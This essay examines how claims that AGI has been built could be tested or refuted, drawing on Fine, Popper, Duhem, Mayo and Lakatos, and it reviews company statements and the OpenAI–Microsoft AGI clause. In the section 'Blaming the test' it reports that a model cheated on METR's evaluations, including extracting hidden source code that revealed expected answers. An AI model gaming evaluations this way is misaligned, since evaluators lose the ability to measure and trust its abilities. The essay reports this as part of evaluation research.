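Suppose a company announces that it has built AGI while people still disagree about what the term means. Someone who thinks AGI is a real property can say the announcement is already true or false, even if nobody can tell which. An operationalist will say the company has claimed nothing definite until it names a test. Someone who thinks the term refers to nothing definite may doubt that any test could settle the matter. But if the machine were a pocket calculator, all three would reject the announcement without first agreeing on a definition.

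### Claims that come out the same on every sharpening

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine explained how a sentence can be true or false even when it contains a vague word. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Fine proposed that a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. One of his examples is an invented word, "nice", which applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13, with no rule for the numbers in between. "20 is nice" is true however we complete the rule, but "14 is nice" is true on some completions and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

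The same method works for AGI. Imagine that testers give a system 1,000 office tasks in January and again in December. It matches a professional on 40% of them in January and 75% in December. Both times, it needs ten times as much practice as a person to learn a new task. Suppose also that there are three permissible ways to make "AGI" precise.

| Sharpening of "AGI" | January (40%) | December (75%) |
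|---|---|---|
| Does at least 60% of the tasks | No | Yes |
| Does at least 90% of the tasks | No | No |
| Does at least 60% of the tasks and needs at most twice as much practice as a person | No | No |

"The system was AGI in January" is false on every sharpening, so it is settled. "The system was AGI in December" is true on one sharpening and false on two, so it is unsettled. More testing wouldn't settle it, because we already know how well the system performs. The two-to-one split doesn't make the claim false either, because supervaluation counts a claim as false only if it is false on every sharpening. But if the company had made its announcement in January, the results would have refuted it without anyone choosing a definition. So a missing specification prevents some tests, but not all.

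A combination of claims can be settled even when each claim alone is not. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the two terms precise puts one shade in both categories. Similarly, a company might tell investors that its system is AGI and tell regulators that it isn't. Neither statement is settled, but no single precise definition of AGI makes both true.

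The company could reply that it meant different things by "AGI" each time. This excuse is stronger if the word is ambiguous than if it is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, an ambiguous word can change its meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", whereas a vague word has to keep the same sharpening (the same way of making it precise) throughout. If the company gives this reply, it should say which meaning it intended for each audience.

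Supervaluation requires a set of permissible sharpenings, and people also disagree about which sharpenings are permissible. Agüera y Arcas thinks breadth alone is enough for AGI, and he counts the language models of 2023 as AGI. If his sharpening is permissible, "GPT-4 is AGI" is at best unsettled, though many of his opponents think it is plainly false. In the toy case, a fourth sharpening that required only 30% of the tasks would unsettle the claim about January. Adding a sharpening can unsettle a claim but cannot settle one, so anyone whose claim would otherwise be shown false has a reason to propose another.

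Fine recognised that the boundary between permissible and impermissible sharpenings may itself be vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge sharpenings by how simple and fruitful they are and by how much existing usage they preserve. A sharpening that counted a spreadsheet as AGI would fit existing usage badly. These standards rule out extreme sharpenings, but they don't settle whether Agüera y Arcas is right about breadth.

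Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, object to making vague terms precise by stipulation. If there is no fact about whether a man with hair on one ninth of his head is bald, they argue, then that is part of what "bald" means. A rule that counts him as bald therefore changes the meaning instead of making it more exact, much like counting ketchup as a vegetable for a school lunch programme. They may be right about meaning, but the objection matters less in a dispute about AGI. If a claim is false on every definition that the two sides would accept, they have no reason to keep arguing about it, whether or not any of those definitions captures what the word already meant.

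Someone who thinks AGI is a real property has a different reason for caution. In 1750, any reasonable definition of "water" would have covered Putnam's XYZ, an imaginary liquid that seems just like water but isn't H2O, and on Putnam's view all those definitions would have been wrong. Today's definitions of AGI could agree and still be wrong in the same way, though it is hard to believe they are wrong about the calculator.

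### What would refute each kind of claim

Whether we can test a claim also depends on its logical form. Five common claims about AGI look similar, but refuting each would take very different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| "AGI will be built" | Nothing, because it has no deadline |
| "AGI by 2030" | The deadline passes and no system meets even the loosest permissible sharpening |
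| "This system is AGI" | The system fails something that every permissible sharpening requires |
| "We know how to build AGI" | The speakers follow their method, with the resources they said they needed, and don't get AGI |
| "AGI is 60% likely by 2030" | No single outcome, though a long record of such forecasts can count against the forecaster |

"AGI will be built" has the same form as Popper's claim that a black swan exists somewhere. Its opposite, "AGI will never be built", is easier to refute because one clear example would be enough.

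A deadline makes it possible to refute a claim, but it can pass without settling the claim. If the best system at the deadline is like the one in December, "AGI by 2030" will remain unsettled. The speaker should also say whether "by 2030" includes that year, and whether a system a company keeps secret would count. Metaculus avoids the problem of secret systems by asking when a system will be publicly known.

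The evidence needed to refute the claim "this system is AGI" depends largely on whether the definition says "any" or "most". Under ARC Prize's definition, a critic would need to find only one skill that people can learn and the system can't. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, a critic would have to show that the system falls short on at least half of economically valuable work.

"We know how to build AGI" is a claim about what the speakers know, so whether they go on to build it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. They might know how but run out of money or decide that it's too dangerous, or their method might fail and they might stumble on another that works. To make the claim testable, they would have to describe the method and say how much time and computing power it needs. Otherwise they can explain any failure by saying that they needed more time or computing power.

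A forecast of 60% is compatible with AGI arriving and with AGI not arriving. We can still score it. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 60% forecast would score

(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if AGI arrives, and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score for one forecast is mostly luck, but the average over a hundred is informative. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 unrelated events. About 60 should happen. If only 40 do, she was either badly wrong about the probabilities or extremely unlucky, since the chance of so few would be below one in 10,000 if her probabilities were right. However, nobody can make 100 unrelated forecasts about the arrival of AGI. Her record has to come from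 other questions, such as elections or benchmark scores, and someone who is good at those may not be good at forecasting AGI.

### Blaming the test

The cook with the flat soufflé might be right about the oven. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists are always in a similar position, because they can never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from a theory T, they also need auxiliary assumptions A about the instruments and the conditions. If the predicted observation O doesn't occur, the logic is

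(T ∧ A) → O, and not O; therefore T is false or A is false.

Nothing in the argument determines which of the two to reject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. Newton's followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air, and many people thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem argued that Newton's followers had also made assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that one of those could have been wrong instead. Physicists later reintroduced particles of light, although not the kind Newton had proposed.

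W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all our beliefs, saying that we could keep any belief "come what may" if we changed enough of the others. If we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street but see none, we could decide we are on the wrong street, or even hallucinating. Quine didn't think every such change was sensible, and he noted that people normally prefer small changes. But the silly ones can still be logically consistent, so we need some other reason to reject them.

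Tests of AI systems depend on many auxiliary assumptions. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI blamed the harness, and Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed it. The scoring rule is another assumption, and it mattered even more in a different test of Sol.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests use over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

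METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus.

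Suppose someone had predicted that a model would reach a time horizon of 40 hours by July 2026. METR's usual rule suggests that Sol did not reach it, while the other two rules suggest that it did. A prediction of ten hours would have been true on all three estimates, although the lowest confidence interval extends down to five hours. So supervaluation can help with disputed scoring rules as well as disputed definitions.

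The usual rule counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which is reasonable because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But cheating doesn't mean the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so the rule may underestimate its ability. Excluding these attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a failed prediction could also be blamed on those.

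METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The numbers could have had this problem even if everyone involved had agreed on what "time horizon" meant. Likewise, with an exact definition of AGI, people could still disagree about how to test for it.

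### Severe tests

Even if a company can always blame a failed test on something else, the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that how much a pass proves depends on how easily the company could have failed. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have found flaws in the claim, had there been any. The idea is Popper's, but she thinks he never defined it adequately. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives two conditions for data to support a claim.

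- The data agree with the claim.
- The claim would probably not have passed so well if it were false.

People often check only the first condition. Mayo's example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which promised cancer patients personalised treatment. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for which tumour, and it seemed to predict well. A student revealed that the developers had thrown out over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere applied the same methods but kept the training data separate from the test data, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti objected that they had not used his method. He was blaming an auxiliary assumption, as Duhem said one always can, but his own method could hardly have exposed a bad model.

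Choosing the test afterwards does similar damage. Suppose that a company's claim to have built AGI is false, and that there are five independent tests, each of which a false claim has a 0.2 probability of passing. If the company names one test in advance, it has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If it runs all five and announces whichever one it passes, the probability that it will have something to announce is

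1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 0.67.

We should now expect the company to pass at least one test even if its claim is false, so a pass is no longer fairly good evidence. With ten tests, the probability of at least one pass rises to 0.89. To bring it back down to 0.2 with five tests, the company would need harder tests, each of which it would have only about a 4% chance of passing if the claim were false. It could also promise to pass all five of the original tests, which would happen about once in 3,000 attempts if the claim were false.

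Real tests of AI are not independent, since a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. If the five tests always gave the same result, choosing between them afterwards would make no difference and the probability would stay at 0.2. The true probability is probably somewhere between 0.2 and the figure for independent tests. Choosing a test afterwards is also a problem when sceptics do it, because a critic who runs five tests and reports only the one the system failed has not tested the system severely either.

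The lack of an agreed specification weakens claims like "this system is AGI" mainly by giving a company more chances to pass, because each permissible definition brings its own tests. Such a claim can still fail, as the January claim did, but passing is weaker evidence unless the company chose its definition beforehand.

Some statisticians deny that it matters when a test was chosen or what the person running it intended. They hold that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are if the claim is true, compared with how probable they are if a rival claim is true. Mayo replies that this makes it too easy to invent a winning hypothesis after seeing the data. She quotes the statistician George Barnard, who remarked that there is always the rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". If a company defined AGI by listing what its new model can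 do, the definition would fit the model just as perfectly.

For the five tests, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If the company publishes all five results, readers on both sides will see the four failures. If it publishes only the pass, they should take into account that it picked the best of five. Either way, the company should say how many tests it ran.

Mayo also objects to comparing a claim with a single rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and fits "90% of swans are white", but it would be absurd to conclude that 90% of swans are white, because 30% or 60% would fit too. Similarly, when a model does well on unfamiliar games, that may refute the claim that it only repeats its training data. It doesn't show that the model is AGI, because the model could be flexible in games and still fail at a job that lasts a month.

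A test can be named in advance and still not be severe. Mayo warns that people can fix a hypothesis beforehand and still be biased, and a company could announce a test it knows its model will pass. She also thinks the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. For example, a detective who finds a suspect through a fingerprint can still use it as evidence, because it would probably not have matched an innocent person.

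### Revising a definition and rescuing a claim

A rule against ever changing a definition or blaming a test would be too strict. When Newton's theory failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated where an eighth would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the oddity remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

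The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say what makes such a change legitimate. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) and later work, he proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. In what he called a research programme, scientists protect a hard core of laws, such as Newton's, by revising the auxiliary hypotheses around it. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, the programme is in good health if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true. Allan's *Imre Lakatos* describes the corresponding fault as ad hoc changes that reduce a theory's content, so that it rules out less than before.

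Le Verrier's predictions of the planets Neptune and Vulcan both meet this standard, because he told astronomers where to look. They found Neptune but not Vulcan. Saying afterwards that Vulcan existed but was invisible would only have been a way to avoid admitting that the prediction had failed.

The standard also applies to definitions of AGI. Suppose a company says that AGI means doing 90% of a list of 1,000 tasks, and that its next model will be AGI. The model does 75% of them, and the company then says that 70% was always a more reasonable threshold. This change is a rescue because the new claim allows results that the old one ruled out, including the one that just occurred, and predicts nothing new.

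Suppose instead that the company keeps the 90% threshold but finds that 200 of the tasks have faulty answer keys, which mark correct work as wrong. Without those tasks, the model has completed 750 of the remaining 800, or 94%. This change also turns a failure into a pass, so it deserves suspicion, but it leads to predictions that could turn out false. Independent checkers should find the same faults, and other companies' models should have trouble with the same 200 tasks. If both predictions come true, the company was right to blame the test.

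Sceptics can make honest revisions too. For example, Legg and Hutter discounted Deep Blue because it couldn't cope with a change in the rules of chess, a reason anyone could check. But if a sceptic defines general intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet, no machine could ever prove her wrong.

Lakatos's standard doesn't set how long a programme may go without success before its supporters should give up, and a promising idea may need decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought success depends largely on the talent, determination and resources of a programme's supporters. A rich company can afford to keep revising its programme for a long time, and it may eventually find a revision that works.

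Applying the standard also requires knowing how the threshold was set. A company that says "our system is AGI because it does 70% of the tasks" may have chosen 70% in advance, in which case the claim could be fair, or it may have lowered the threshold from 90% to save the claim, and nobody could tell which from the sentence alone.

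## Company claims about AGI and the contract that depended on one

To find out whether a company has lowered its threshold, we need to know what it said, what it meant by "AGI" at the time, and who was supposed to judge. The table lists these for eight statements from 2025 and 2026, five of them from OpenAI.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Definition in force | Deadline | Adjudicator | Outcome by early December 2026 |
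|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | Presumably OpenAI's charter | None | None | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with further conditions | Early 2027 | None | Falling due |
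| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated research intern" by September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, spring 2026 | AGI already exists | An AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even a short-lived one | None | None | Disputed |
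| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, spring 2026 | "basically 70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | "the next couple years" | None | Open |
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system that he would call AGI | None given | End of 2026 | Altman | No announcement |
| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | None given | None | Users, and people looking back in a few years | Disputed |
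| Huang, September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None given | None | None | Disputed |

No one outside the companies had the authority to rule on these claims. But for six months, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave a panel of experts that authority over any declaration of AGI.

### Knowing how to build AGI

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). He gave no method, schedule or budget, so nobody can test the claim as it stands.

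He did add a prediction for the same year, quoted in TIME, that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes this nearly impossible to refute, but some of Altman's later remarks count against it. In November 2026 he said that at the start of that year AI "was mostly not able to do a lot of white-collar jobs", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he also thinks the industry, including himself, was too ambitious about timelines. Agents could still have changed the output of some companies in 2025, but he doesn't seem to think they joined the workforce that year.

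The blog post encouraged rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI. Two weeks later, Altman asked fans to cut their expectations "100x". In another interview that month, he said he would rather talk about levels of progress than ask "is it AGI, or is it not AGI?" He then mentioned that the ARC-AGI challenge set a pass mark of 85% and that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5%. PYMNTS reported this under a headline saying the model had passed an "AGI threshold", although the 85% was the pass mark for one set of puzzles and Altman had just said he would rather not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question.

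In August 2025, when asked about GPT-5, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025), which reproduces the interview, reports his reason: rapid progress makes the concept harder to define. Windows Central reports that he later suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

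In early 2026 Altman went further and told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI. *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (Lalwani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed, and that Altman then described his remark as spiritual rather than literal. A few days before Astra launched, he called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). But he also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

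Altman can consistently dislike a word and still use it, as most of us do with some words. The exchange about Forbes is more troubling. If someone says a thing has happened and, after an objection, says he didn't mean it literally, he has withdrawn the claim without conceding that it was wrong. To prevent this, Popper asked people to say beforehand what would refute their claims.

### Percentages and an era

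In a spring 2026 interview, Alex Kantrowitz, who runs the technology publication Big Technology, asked Brockman how close AI was to AGI. Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," as R&D World reports. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though it would still be much better at some things than others.

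The explanation is more useful than the percentage because it can be tested. In 2028, testers could draw up a long list of computer tasks and count how many an AI system fails. People might argue about how many failures "almost any" allows, but a system that failed a third of the tasks would clearly fall short.

The percentage could mean the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of the work that OpenAI has finished, or how strongly Brockman feels that AGI is already here. These can differ widely. Suppose each additional tenth of the tasks takes twice as much effort to automate as the tenth before. The first eight tenths then take 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255 units of effort, and all ten take 1,023, so a company that had automated 80% of the tasks would have done about a quarter of the work.

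Brockman's remarks about Astra came about five months later. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the press briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Fried, Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

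So Brockman stated his own belief and declined to make it a company claim. Live Science reports that he also predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding that "it might be about this model". This prediction could be wrong, since by 2028 most people might credit a later system or still deny that AGI exists. But it is only indirectly about Astra, because it concerns what people will say, and they might just get used to calling such systems AGI.

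OpenAI could have offered better evidence. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and it has its own benchmarks of such work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of them was absent from the launch. The omission doesn't show that the model did badly, but results of this kind would best support a claim to have met the charter's definition.

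In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praises Alan Turing for proposing a test in 1950 instead of trying to define intelligence. Turing thought the question of whether a machine is intelligent was too unclear to answer, so he asked whether people could tell the machine from a human in conversation. Brockman agrees when the interviewer suggests that the meaning of AGI is still unsettled.

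His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) collects three from a ten-day period. Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI (Heath, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Then Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

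OpenAI cannot both have reached AGI and be 80% of the way to it under a single definition. Brockman and Chen may have had different definitions in mind, or Brockman may be more impressed by the same model. Huxiu concludes that AGI has not arrived, since the argument would have stopped if it had. That doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently could keep arguing about any machine, however capable.

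### Two announcements from Nvidia

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI. In spring 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, his definition of AGI was an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app went viral only briefly before it "kind of dies away". Huang added that 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia.

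He deserves some credit for saying what he meant and volunteering something that his AGI could not do, because this lets critics see that the claim is much weaker than it sounds. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and running a large company is surely part of that work.

The definition is also easy to apply if an agent has actually created such an app, because investors' valuations would show whether it was worth a billion dollars. It is harder to apply if the claim is only that today's agents *could* create one. If 10,000 people asked an agent to build a successful app and every app failed, Huang could say that the agents had the ability but were unlucky, since nearly all apps that people build fail too. No one could refute him unless he first said how often an agent should succeed.

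A billion-dollar app is also weak evidence of *general* intelligence. Simple games have made a lot of money, sometimes because of good timing, and an agent that could make one might be unable to do a company's accounts.

In September, after the launch of Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he pointed to Astra as the milestone and noted that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems. If Astra was the milestone, AGI did not exist in the spring, so either his first announcement was premature or he had changed what he meant by the term. Nobody can tell which, because he gave no definition this time.

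Huang gains if customers believe his chips produce AGI, so he had a reason to make his announcement whether or not it was true. This doesn't make him wrong, but it does make the announcement weak evidence.

### Forecasts that are falling due

According to a second report by Fortune (2025), Elon Musk said that AGI might occur as soon as 2025 or 2026. Although the forecast gives dates, it will not be proven false if AGI has not occurred by the end of 2026, because "might" and "as soon as" both allow for a later date.

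In advice to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Huxiu calls this the only official timetable from the head of a leading AI company, although OpenAI has also set itself dated goals.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has several conditions, and a system has to meet all of them. A critic can therefore show that the best system doesn't qualify by finding one condition it fails. For example, a system that answers every question in biology but loses track of a project after two days would not qualify, because powerful AI has to be able to work alone for weeks.

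"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" remains the least clear part, because "smarter" could mean better at answering questions or better at making discoveries. A person can answer more questions correctly than a great scientist and still never discover anything. Altman, a competitor, seemed to support the claim when he told an oil industry conference in November that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" in January and was now mostly smarter, but he didn't make clear which meaning he intended.

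"Early 2027" has no exact end either, though it will clearly be over by summer. Anthropic named no one to judge the forecast, so its own statements will be important evidence. If in July 2027 Anthropic still describes powerful AI as something in the future, the forecast will have failed. If it says powerful AI has arrived, outsiders will want to see which of Amodei's conditions it checked and how.

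Huxiu reports that Altman predicted OpenAI would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI. He gave no criteria, he is the judge, and nobody outside OpenAI needs to see the system, so the forecast is close to a prediction about how he will use the word. At an Amazon conference in early December he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports no announcement of AGI.

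OpenAI has tried replacing AGI with narrower goals. In October 2025 it said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities.

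This is one of the better claims in the table because it has a date and a reasonably specific description. An intern who needed constant rescue would plainly not meet it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Human interns also need help, and the definition allows for human direction, so how much this counts against the claim depends on whether the person answered a quick question or redid the difficult part.

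Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents and graded the work. If it also settled on the exact definition only after it had the results, the test was not very severe. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI published the tasks and the failures, or let another group repeat the measurements.

This problem is clearer in the goal for 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. It is sensible not to try to satisfy everyone, but they could write down their own definition now.

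### The AGI clause

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and received the right to use its technology in return. For years, an unusual clause in the contract would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, the clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission, because AGI was considered too important to belong to one company.

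Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from version to version in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies never published the contract, so some of its terms are known only from press reports.

| Date | Terms | Source of the terms | Gap closed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI licenses "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | Published announcement | Microsoft's licence has a limit | No public test for the limit |
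| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Press report of December 2024 | A number replaces a description | Someone must judge what a system is able to earn |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts verifies any declaration by OpenAI | Published announcement | OpenAI can't settle the matter alone | No public criteria or list of members |
| February 2026 | The definition and the process stay the same | Published joint statement | Confirms that the contract contains a definition | The definition remains secret |
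| April 2026 | Fixed dates, whatever progress OpenAI makes | Published announcement | No one has to identify AGI | None for the contract |

OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in 2019, but a definition that works in a mission statement may not work in a contract, and Microsoft needed to know when its rights would end. According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, using some impressive model as the excuse.

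The profit test would have addressed part of that worry. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This makes commercial sense because Microsoft would have kept its access until OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

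A profit threshold does not work as a definition of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its system for selling advertisements is AGI. Conversely, a machine that could do any job might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away to hospitals. The companies may not have cared, since they only needed a condition that would trigger a payment.

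Even as a trigger, the test left room for dispute, because the reported wording is "ability to generate", not "has generated". Suppose OpenAI launched a system that earned $5 billion in its first year, and forecast that it would earn $100 billion over ten years. OpenAI could say that the system had the ability, and Microsoft could reply that a competitor might take its customers in the second year. An accountant could have counted past profits, but the companies would have had to agree about future ones.

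Without the contract, outsiders also can't tell whether the profit test replaced OpenAI's power to declare AGI. Huxiu describes the test as a second trigger alongside a declaration by the board, which would have let the board end some of Microsoft's rights well before profits reached $100 billion. The Information's "only when" suggests that the profit test was the only trigger.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended two things.

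- OpenAI would no longer have to share its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run to 2030.

Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI was declared. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI, so it would have lost less from a declaration than before.

A lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year, for example, each year's delay would have cost OpenAI another $10 billion. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, so it was sensible to have a third party decide.

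The Decoder complains that the companies did not say what criteria the panel would use or who would sit on it. The choice of members could have decided the outcome. Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature that current models already have human-level intelligence, might have approved a system that Hendrycks and colleagues would have rejected for lacking long-term memory. A panel can apply a vague standard, as juries do when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. But juries have centuries of earlier cases to guide them, and this panel would have had no earlier decisions about AGI to follow.

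The same agreement contained a much clearer rule. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies didn't publish the limits, saying only that they were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Still, engineers from both companies could measure computing power without agreeing on what counts as intelligence.

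In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. This is evidence that the contract did define AGI, which Huxiu denies. But readers had not seen the definition, so they couldn't compare it with the charter or the reported profit test.

The companies then dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published don't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman's answer to the reporter in September supports that inference.

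The companies said their reasons were simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability. These are believable, since two companies that plan to spend many billions on data centres would prefer to know when their obligations end, and a fixed date of 2032 can't be disputed. They may have had other reasons, but the order of events isn't evidence of them, and Huxiu's commentator rightly declines to guess at a motive.

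The change did affect what OpenAI's leaders could say. If Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era in March 2026, they would have asked whether he was starting the process that led to the panel. He would have had to say no and explain why, or begin a dispute with one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. In September he could say it without facing either consequence. That made the claim weaker evidence of what he believed, because a claim is generally better evidence of belief when the speaker has something to lose by being wrong.

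### Musk's lawsuit

A court might have had to decide what AGI means before any panel did. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that GPT-4 was already AGI. If he was right, Microsoft's licence did not cover GPT-4, because it was limited to pre-AGI technology.

The allegation looks weak on most definitions. GPT-4 could not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 27 points out of 100. The allegation is stronger if breadth alone is enough for AGI, as Agüera y Arcas thinks. A judge would probably have started with the charter, because OpenAI wrote it, and might have been able to reject the allegation without defining "most" more precisely.

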